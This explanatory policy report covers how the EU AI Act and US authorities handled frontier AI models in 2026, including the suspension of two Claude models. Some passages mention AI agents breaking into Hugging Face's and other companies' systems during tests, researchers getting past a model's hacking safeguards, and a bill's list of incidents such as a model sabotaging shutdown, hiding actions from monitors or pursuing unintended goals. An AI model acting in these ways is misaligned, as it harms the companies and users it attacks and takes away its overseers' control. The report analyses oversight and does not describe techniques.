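Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that developers are expected under the Act to know before training ends, because they have to allocate computing power in advance. The developer may argue in its notification that the model is an exception. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, explains that this argument has to be about the model's capabilities. A developer that used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a mediocre chatbot might succeed,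 but Tern's developer would find it hard to explain away 14 working attacks. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its label. If the Commission designated the model itself, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

A developer whose model has the label must test it (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These duties still apply if the developer releases the model openly, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

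### Computing power as a proxy for danger

A developer can count computing operations in advance, as under California's law, but testing for dangerous capabilities requires a finished model, skilled testers and some agreement about what to test. The EU's threshold was also meant to capture only the most advanced models, which then came from a handful of companies, as the European Commission explained in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

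The threshold of 10^25 operations becomes less accurate over time in two ways. Suppose the computing power needed for a given skill halves every year. A model that needed 4 × 10^25 operations in 2024 would need only 1 × 10^25 in 2026, which no longer exceeds the threshold. Meanwhile, richer developers train ever larger models, so a fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are far from the frontier. Lowering the threshold would help with the first problem but make the second worse. Counting training operations also misses risks that arise later, since a model can become more dangerous when someone gives it better tools or more time to work on each task.

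Computing power therefore works best as a first filter, and the Act mostly uses it as one. A developer can contest the presumption, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when they no longer reflect the state of the art. But an efficient but dangerous model can escape designation if nobody notices it. The scientific panel can help by sending a warning even when it only suspects that a model meets the criteria for designation.

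### Sixty scientists and their conflicts of interest

The Commission took applications in the summer of 2025 and announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. Most work in universities, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires members to have expertise and, if suitable candidates apply, requires one to three members from each EU country and each of the EU's close partners, such as Norway. Nationals of these countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats, which leaves at most 12 for the rest of the world, where most frontier developers are based. Members serve for two years and can be reappointed.

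Members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They declare their interests, including relevant interests of close family, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The Commission can dismiss a member who breaks the rules.

The harder cases involve experts whose employers work with developers. Hjalmar Wijk, who investigated the Hugging Face break-in for METR, sits on the panel, and METR has an agreement to assess part of OpenAI's training. The regulation doesn't make clear whether an employer's agreement counts as a conflict for the member. It also doesn't specify whether such a member must abstain from a vote about an OpenAI model, though the panel's rules of procedure might. Excluding these experts altogether would deprive the panel of some of the few scientists who have studied a developer from the inside, so it seems better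 to publish their links and keep them off the relevant cases.

The panel also depends on the authority it advises. The Commission picks the members, appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation and provides the secretariat. Members can start work on an alert without a request, but the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the World Internet Conference study, as chair. Yoshua Bengio is also a member, so he now sits on three of the bodies that identify AI risks.

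### A qualified alert about Tern

The formal warning is called a qualified alert. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel issue one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk label. Suppose Tern is on sale in Europe, and a panel member who studies industrial security finds that it can write attacks on a pump controller that utilities in several countries use.

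1. The member wants to see the developer's own test results. With the support of 20 of the 60 members, the panel's rapporteur for the task could ask the Commission to request them, but the AI Office may refuse. She decides that her own tests are enough.
2. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority, 31 members, and 34 vote for it. The text sets out the facts and the reasons for the alert and names a contact at the developer.
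3. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act or close the alert. If it first asks for more information, the two weeks start only when the information arrives.
4. The office decides to act, informs the board on which the member states sit, and asks the developer for information. The developer sends its own result, 3 percent.
5. The office consults the board again and orders an evaluation by independent experts, who measure 7 percent.
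6. The Commission discusses the result with the developer, which offers to check customers' identities and to block requests about pump controllers. The Commission makes the offer legally binding.
7. Customers soon find a way around the block, and the Commission asks the developer to withdraw Tern from the European market.

The Commission has more power at the fifth step than the evaluators OpenAI invited in 2026. *Article 92* of the AI Act lets the Commission request access to the model, including its source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds that this may include the model's weights and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so it can't see which tests the experts are running. The developer may object to an expert who isn't independent, but it can't choose one. When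 judging independence, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared ownership or staff, which is a stricter rule than the one for panel members.

The Act has nothing like Tern's 5 percent limit. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", and officials would have to judge whether 7 percent qualifies. Oddly, the article doesn't attach the same condition to withdrawing a model, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect good evidence before upholding this more drastic step.

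A developer that ignores a request for these measures risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. That is more than the fine that made delay cheaper for Tern's developer in the earlier example. A fine of that size could change a large company's decision if the company expected the Commission to impose it.

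Suppose the AI Office takes its two weeks, gives the developer three weeks to reply, and spends eight weeks on the evaluation and four on discussions. Anyone can keep buying Tern during those 17 weeks. Only the first stage has a fixed time limit. In an emergency, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have infringed the Act. The duty to reduce systemic risks is broad, so the Commission should often be able to find an apparent infringement. But this power comes from the Commission's procedural regulation, not from Article 93, and a developer might challenge it in court.

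### Who names the risks under the Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail about which dangers a developer should look for. Most of that detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted the Code after consulting companies, civil society and others. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

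The safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks by considering possible harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and how the model's abilities, tendencies and uses could lead to those harms.

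The compulsory list stops a company from leaving out an awkward subject, as OpenAI did when it removed persuasion from its framework. Tern's developer would have to assess cyberattacks, though it might still overlook pumps. The search for other risks is more flexible but easier to do badly. If a company concludes that emotional dependence on its chatbot isn't a systemic risk, the AI Office has to find the flaw in its reasoning. Signatories also write their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, so developers make the first choice of limits, as they do in California. The EU differs in that the Commission can step in when it thinks a limit is too weak.

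OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed the Code. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

Critics thought the industry had too much influence on the text. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained that developers had better access to the drafters than civil society did. An early draft required companies to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but they now need to consider it only as part of their own search for other risks. The change is some evidence of industry influence, but it could also reflect a reasonable decision to concentrate on sudden, severe harms. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the drafters did not give the companies everything they wanted.

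Bengio and Matthias Samwald each chaired a group that drafted the Code's safety chapter, and both now sit on the scientific panel. They know better than almost anyone what the Code means, but they may be slow to notice a risk that it left out.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data. Chinese companies were among the recipients. The AI Office also told companies how an external evaluation should be done, appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened a channel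 for whistleblowers.

On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control, self-improving AI and the monitoring of models. The Commission's page about the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions no alert. The panel may still have issued one, because the regulation doesn't require the secretariat to publish alerts.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said publicly in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre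 incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen says that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said developers sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

Virkkunen said in November that an investigation could follow but had not begun, although some news outlets called this an investigation. The Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty by mid-October, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

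The Commission says the requests have produced evidence that companies had not volunteered. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier declined to give details, so outsiders can't yet judge how good the answers were.

### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The legal basis for questioning OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack is less certain than the Commission suggests. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, but not testing in real-world conditions. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

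A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but argues that they begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Four members of the European Parliament disagree. One of them, Brando Benifei, led the negotiations on the Act. They say that the current rules do not cover testing and leave Europeans unprotected, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

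The Commission's reading makes practical sense, because a water utility suffers the same damage whether or not the model that attacks it is for sale. But it means that a developer may learn of its legal duties only after the accident, when it is too late to carry them out. The Commission could partly avoid this problem by asking about the 5 percent of agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU. The EU's courts may have to decide. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports similar doubts among legal experts. The July incident was not the only one. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test.

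The EU has also shelved a separate plan for AI liability rules that would have made it easier to hold developers responsible for harm. Fines under the Act go to the public budget, so someone harmed by a rogue AI agent would still have to find another law to sue under.

### Speed, staff and European companies

The Commission sent its specific questions about the attack on Hugging Face 116 days after the attack ended. It had no enforcement powers for the first 20 of those days, and a hasty decision against an American company could easily fail in court. But AI agents can do a great deal of harm in three months. The Commission needs its emergency powers for such cases, and it has not yet shown how quickly it can use them.

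Staffing is the more serious weakness. The AI Office employs around 125 people, and its work on general-purpose models ranges from copyright to biological weapons. Benifei wants it to have more technical staff and the political backing to make decisions quickly. The Commission can appoint outside experts, including panel members, to carry out evaluations, and developers of the most capable models have to pay for external testing. These arrangements save the office a lot of work, but it still needs officials with enough expertise to tell a good evaluation from a poor one.

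The burden on European companies depends on their size. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* classes a language model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. A small company whose model falls between the two thresholds must document it, respect copyright and summarise its training data, but has none of the safety duties unless the Commission designates the model as a systemic risk. American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe face the same rules. European firms that build products on someone else's model may gain, because they are entitled to information about it and can complain to the Commission if the developer breaks the rules.

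The burden will be heaviest for a European company trying to catch up, which will cross the threshold with far less money than its American rivals. Virkkunen told TVN24 that the most important task was to speed up the development of Europe's own base models. The Commission would then be enforcing safety rules against companies it badly wants to succeed, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

The Commission also needs access to American models. The New Indian Express reports that the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of US export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. The Commission can keep a model off the European market if the developer refuses to let it run tests. But if the US government has forbidden the developer to share the model, a fine will not give the Commission's experts access to it.

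## The US government's suspension of two Claude models in June 2026

The US Commerce Department took about a day to force two frontier models off the market, whereas the European Commission spent its first months of enforcement asking questions. On 11 June 2026, Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the US government that his researchers had got round the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. By the next night, Anthropic had switched off Fable and a related model, Claude Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide. Commerce lifted its restrictions 18 days later without publishing the standard it had applied.

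### An order that promised no licences

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

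The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, choose with officials which "trusted partners" should get the model early, and give the government access for up to 30 days before the release to those partners. If Tern's developer planned to give Tern to 20 utilities on 1 September and to everyone else on 1 October, the government could have it from 2 August.

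Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass it, and for a foreign government to learn what American officials fear most. But it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly.

The order adds that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. But this clause doesn't remove any power that an agency already has under another law, and a later section expressly preserves such powers. Commerce's action ten days later therefore probably didn't violate the order, though it must have surprised anyone who had read the clause as a promise. Companies can't enforce the order in court in any case.

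It is unclear how much the order changed before Trump signed it. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but disliked "certain aspects" of it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. But Pompilio (2026) writes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the final text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. If that was the draft Trump had put off signing the day before, the order was hardly scaled back. Politico may also have obtained a version that officials had already revised.

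### Three days on the market

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable to the general public with strong safeguards against hacking, and gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of organisations that use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It is uncertain whether officials then agreed to the release. One person close to Anthropic told Reuters that they approved it, while another told Axios only that they did not object.

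Amazon's researchers found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite safeguards that should have stopped it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon notified Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials. Amazon's warning is more credible because it has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and so had a lot to lose by raising the alarm. Nobody outside the government can judge the other companies' motives without knowing who they are.

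The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday, 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified "national security threat". Sacks, who still advises Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused", according to the Miami Herald. Both sides' accounts could be true if Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable over a weakness that it considered minor and officials had described only vaguely.

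Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's directive, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model anywhere in the world, including inside the United States and at Anthropic. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it shut the models down for everyone.

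### What Lutnick left out

Lutnick gave some explanation, writing that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic had earlier given officials a list of 111 organisations that would get an older version of Mythos, and later added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

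But the directive did not explain what either model could do for a foreign spy, or why the risk required a worldwide restriction. Anthropic received only a verbal account of the alleged safeguard failure. The government did not publish the directive, and the public learned its wording from the press.

Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the failure. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. These were Anthropic's tests of its own product, so they need independent confirmation. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, provided some. She told Axios that the response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives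 and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

The dispute depends on the difference between a narrow failure and a universal one. Suppose Tern's developer trained it to refuse to attack pump controllers. If a user gets Tern to point out one known flaw in one controller, the failure is narrow, and the user has learned little that an older model couldn't have provided. The failure is universal if the same method makes Tern carry out any attack the user wants. Anthropic says nobody had found a universal failure in Fable. Officials maintained that the method used on Fable unlocked dangerous capabilities, but they published no evidence.

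### What Anthropic agreed to

On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable remained restricted. Restoring Mythos first, even though it has fewer safeguards, makes sense if the danger lies mainly in who is using the model.

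Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. By then, the company had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

1. It will give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during the tests.
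2. It will investigate serious safeguard failures quickly, tell officials about them and let them test the repairs.
3. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
4. It will help write a shared, voluntary standard for frontier developers.

Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and it describes the commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it is hard to tell how much the suspension achieved beyond the new filter. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown "would have never happened" if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access.

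### Can an export law switch off a model?

US export law lets the Commerce Department require a company to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad. It can impose this requirement on a single company through a confidential notice called an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Under the same rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country.

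To apply these rules to Fable, Commerce had to treat the model as controlled technology and each user's access to it as a release of that technology. The department's past guidance makes the second step difficult. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a bill that would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks that power.

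Fable's users see its answers but never its weights or source code. Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds a precedent against this argument in the rules, which don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable form as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

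Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises companies on export controls, accepts that the public record gives some support to the fear of foreign intelligence services using these models. However, the regulation Lutnick cited concerns particular countries, while his directive covered every foreign national.

Even if it is legal, export control is poorly suited to stopping a dangerous model. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, Americans, including criminals, could still have used Fable lawfully. The shutdown was worldwide because the company's sign-up process lacked that check, and a developer that had one could keep selling a suspended model to millions of Americans. Export control also can't stop a model made abroad, such as China's Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable in Anthropic's tests.

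### OpenAI and the approved customers

Before the Claude case had ended, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June.

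| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| How | A directive with threatened penalties | A request |
| Who kept access | Nobody at first, then approved organisations for Mythos only | Approved partners |
| When the public could use it | 1 July, Fable only | 9 July |

Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis*. In a public post quoted by SmarterX, he called a required preview for extra safety testing "not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

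He was right to separate the test, which helps officials decide whether a model is safe enough, from the list of customers, which determines who benefits from it first. Security is a good reason to let a power company repair its software before attackers get the same tool. But a bank that gets the model two weeks before its rival also gains a commercial advantage, and an official could award that advantage to a political friend. Publishing the kinds of organisation that qualify for early access would reduce this risk without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

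OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public after more government testing and meetings. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denies that the government had approved the release: "No such permission is required or granted." That may be legally correct, but OpenAI had just watched a rival lose its two best models and had an obvious reason to wait until officials were satisfied. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, made the pressure explicit at a congressional hearing in July. He said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the executive order (S&P Global, 2026).

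Altman said that OpenAI made many changes during its talks with officials, which is some evidence that the review was useful (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*, 2026). But a change that satisfies an official doesn't necessarily make a model safer, so outsiders can conclude little from his statement until they know what the changes were.

### Testers who can't block, and a department that can

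The UK and US governments also have specialist testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which can examine a model and report their findings but can't block its release. Developers mostly work with them voluntarily. The Commerce Department could block Fable, but it published no test that Fable had failed.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the department had expert testers available. When members of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that assessing models was CAISI's job. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department restricted a model whose safeguards its own experts considered strong.

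The two judgements could both be right, because very strong safeguards might still be too weak for an exceptionally dangerous model. CAISI could clear up much of the confusion by publishing a summary of its results without the technical details.

The arrangement also gives developers more reason to be guarded about showing CAISI unfinished work, because its findings can lead its parent department to ban the product. The UK institute has less of this problem, since its findings about an American model can't by themselves trigger an American export ban. A simple safeguard would be to separate routine testing from enforcement and tell developers in advance which findings CAISI must pass on.

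### Did the danger justify speed and secrecy?

Kessler's brief evidence to Congress is the closest thing to a public defence of the directive. A fuller defence might be that the government was right to act at once and in private. On this view, attackers could have used Fable to do serious damage within days, so there was no time for a hearing, and publicity would have shown them where to look. Officials could also judge the danger themselves, because they had testers and secret intelligence.

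The claim of urgency is plausible for the first day or two. Anthropic says Mythos is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. On that Friday afternoon, an official could not rule out that a method that unlocked a little of this ability would soon unlock the rest.

Suppose officials think there is a 5 percent chance that a newly discovered method unlocks all of Tern's hacking skills, and that attackers would then do $1 billion of damage a day. The expected damage from leaving Tern available is $50 million a day. If a shutdown would cost its users $20 million a day, officials should order one. If new tests two days later lead officials to lower their estimate to 1 percent, the expected damage falls to $10 million a day, and Tern should go back on sale.

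Urgency can justify a shutdown on Friday, but it doesn't necessarily justify one that lasts 18 days. If other models could do everything Fable did in Amazon's report, a competent team could probably have confirmed it within a few days. This confirmation wouldn't have ruled out a worse failure later, but it would have removed much of the reason to treat this one as an emergency.

The emergency was also less sudden than it appeared. Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned launch. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials therefore had time to write down what would justify a shutdown.

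There was a good reason to hide the technique from the public, but it didn't justify withholding details from Anthropic, which had to repair the weakness, or keeping quiet about the standard the model had to meet. The failure itself became public anyway, since Anthropic announced that evening that the government believed someone had found one. The secrecy may even have done harm. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking skills of every frontier model, and a private letter to one developer did not warn the others.

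The hardest part to assess is whether officials could judge the danger. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. The government had some knowledge to draw on, because it had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. But only about a day passed between Jassy's warning and the directive, and Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision. The directive took two models away from customers worldwide, yet it required less review than an ordinary export licence application. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review those applications, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter.

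The argument also depends on the assumption that nothing milder would have worked. When Fable's filters block a request, Anthropic sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic might have been able to send every cybersecurity request to that model for a few days and keep Fable running for everything else. The government's case is stronger if Anthropic refused any such compromise and weaker if officials never proposed one.

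### No criteria, no reasons and no appeal

Four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who could decide to restore access. Developers would need the same answers to know whether their next model was at risk.

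An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government. This rough criterion is better than nothing, but it defines the limit by one company's product, and officials alone would decide which rivals had reached it. Herrera and Nolan relay press accounts that officials also wanted safeguards for Fable that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say that no current model has such safeguards. If they are right, this requirement can't help anyone choose which models to suspend.

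Anthropic is drafting an alternative with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a safeguard failure by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. The single flaw in a pump controller would get a low score for added ability if older models could find it too, whereas a method that unlocked all of Tern's skills would score high. The scale is sensible, but the companies that would face a shutdown are helping to write it, so the government should at least set the score that triggers action.

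Defenders of discretion can reply that detailed rules would soon become outdated, and that a published threshold might help developers stay just below it. Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier releases, but doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security." These are fair arguments against fixing every technical detail in law, but they don't explain why the government couldn't tell Anthropic in writing what was wrong with Fable.

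Anthropic could apply for a licence, but the department that had imposed the restriction would decide the application, and Anthropic would have had to guess what to prove. Another option was to sue. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion, a litigation-technology company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. Few companies could wait for a judge while their best product was off the market, so a developer in Anthropic's position has a strong reason to accept the government's terms even if it expects to win in court.

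### A company the government already disliked

Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration well before June. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. In August a judge called these measures illegal and baseless, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's evidence for them as "slim."

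That case concerned a different department and a different decision, so it doesn't prove that Lutnick acted out of hostility. Anthropic's own claim that no other model could match Mythos at hacking was also a technical reason to treat the company differently. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is further evidence against a simple vendetta, although Anthropic had received an order rather than a request. But the Pentagon dispute is a good reason not to take the government's motives on trust. Applying a published test to every developer would protect both disfavoured companies and honest officials who might be suspected of bias.

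The directive also raises a free-speech problem. US courts have treated published computer code as protected speech in earlier cases. Legion argues that Fable and its answers are informational materials, which Congress has exempted from economic sanctions. Lutnick used a different law, but the export rules have a similar exception for widely distributed software.

The government could reply that it restricted a hacking tool, not an opinion. That argument is fairly strong for code that breaks into a server but weaker for everything else Fable could write, since the directive also stopped a foreign student in Boston from asking it about Roman history. An order limited to Fable's cybersecurity functions would have been easier to defend.

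Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models if it does so through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process could still be fast. The government could suspend a model immediately, give the developer written reasons within two days, and let the suspension expire after a week unless a judge with access to the secret evidence extended it. Under those rules, the government could still have suspended Fable on the Friday night, but Lutnick would have had to defend the decision within a week.

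## Proposals in Congress to let government block or shut down a model

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on export law to stop Fable because Congress has never given any official express power to halt a dangerous AI model. Three proposals from the second half of 2026 would create that power. The American AI Security Act would make developers wait for a review by the National Security Agency (NSA) before releasing a model. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown after an incident. A draft bill by Anthropic would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to suspend a model. It is not clear that any of them would have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face.

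### A reviewer, a switch and a judge

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require a developer to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and before the release of any substantially modified version. The NSA would then make recommendations, which the developer would generally have to carry out before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

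Commerce would write the detailed regulations with the Defense Department, the NSA and others, and together they would have to decide how much danger is too much. According to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, reviewers would ask whether someone could use the model to launch a cyberattack or help build a weapon. Almost any good programming model could help an attacker a little, so a reviewer who took that question literally could object to all of them.

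The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, deals with models already in use. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require large operators to keep the technical means to suspend or shut down their systems. DHS could order them to act after any of four "covered incidents":

1. The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
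3. It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires any harm. The fourth is broad enough to include a customer-service agent that gives refunds against instructions, although DHS could order only a proportionate response, such as suspending one account. Under the text, an incident must have occurred before DHS could order a response, although Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a power over models that the government "deems too dangerous". For a credible risk that has not yet caused an incident, DHS would consider requiring operators to prepare milder steps, such as disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

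Politico obtained Anthropic's draft AI safety bill in October. *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, says that under the draft, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. The department could then ask a judge to halt a model, but no agency or officer could suspend one without a judge.

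| | American AI Security Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "Covered foundation models", under rules from Commerce | Systems whose training would cost over $100 million at US cloud prices, if the operator earned at least $500 million from them the year before | The most powerful models |
| Risks | Serious cyber threats; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | The four kinds of incident | Cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that evade their developer's controls |
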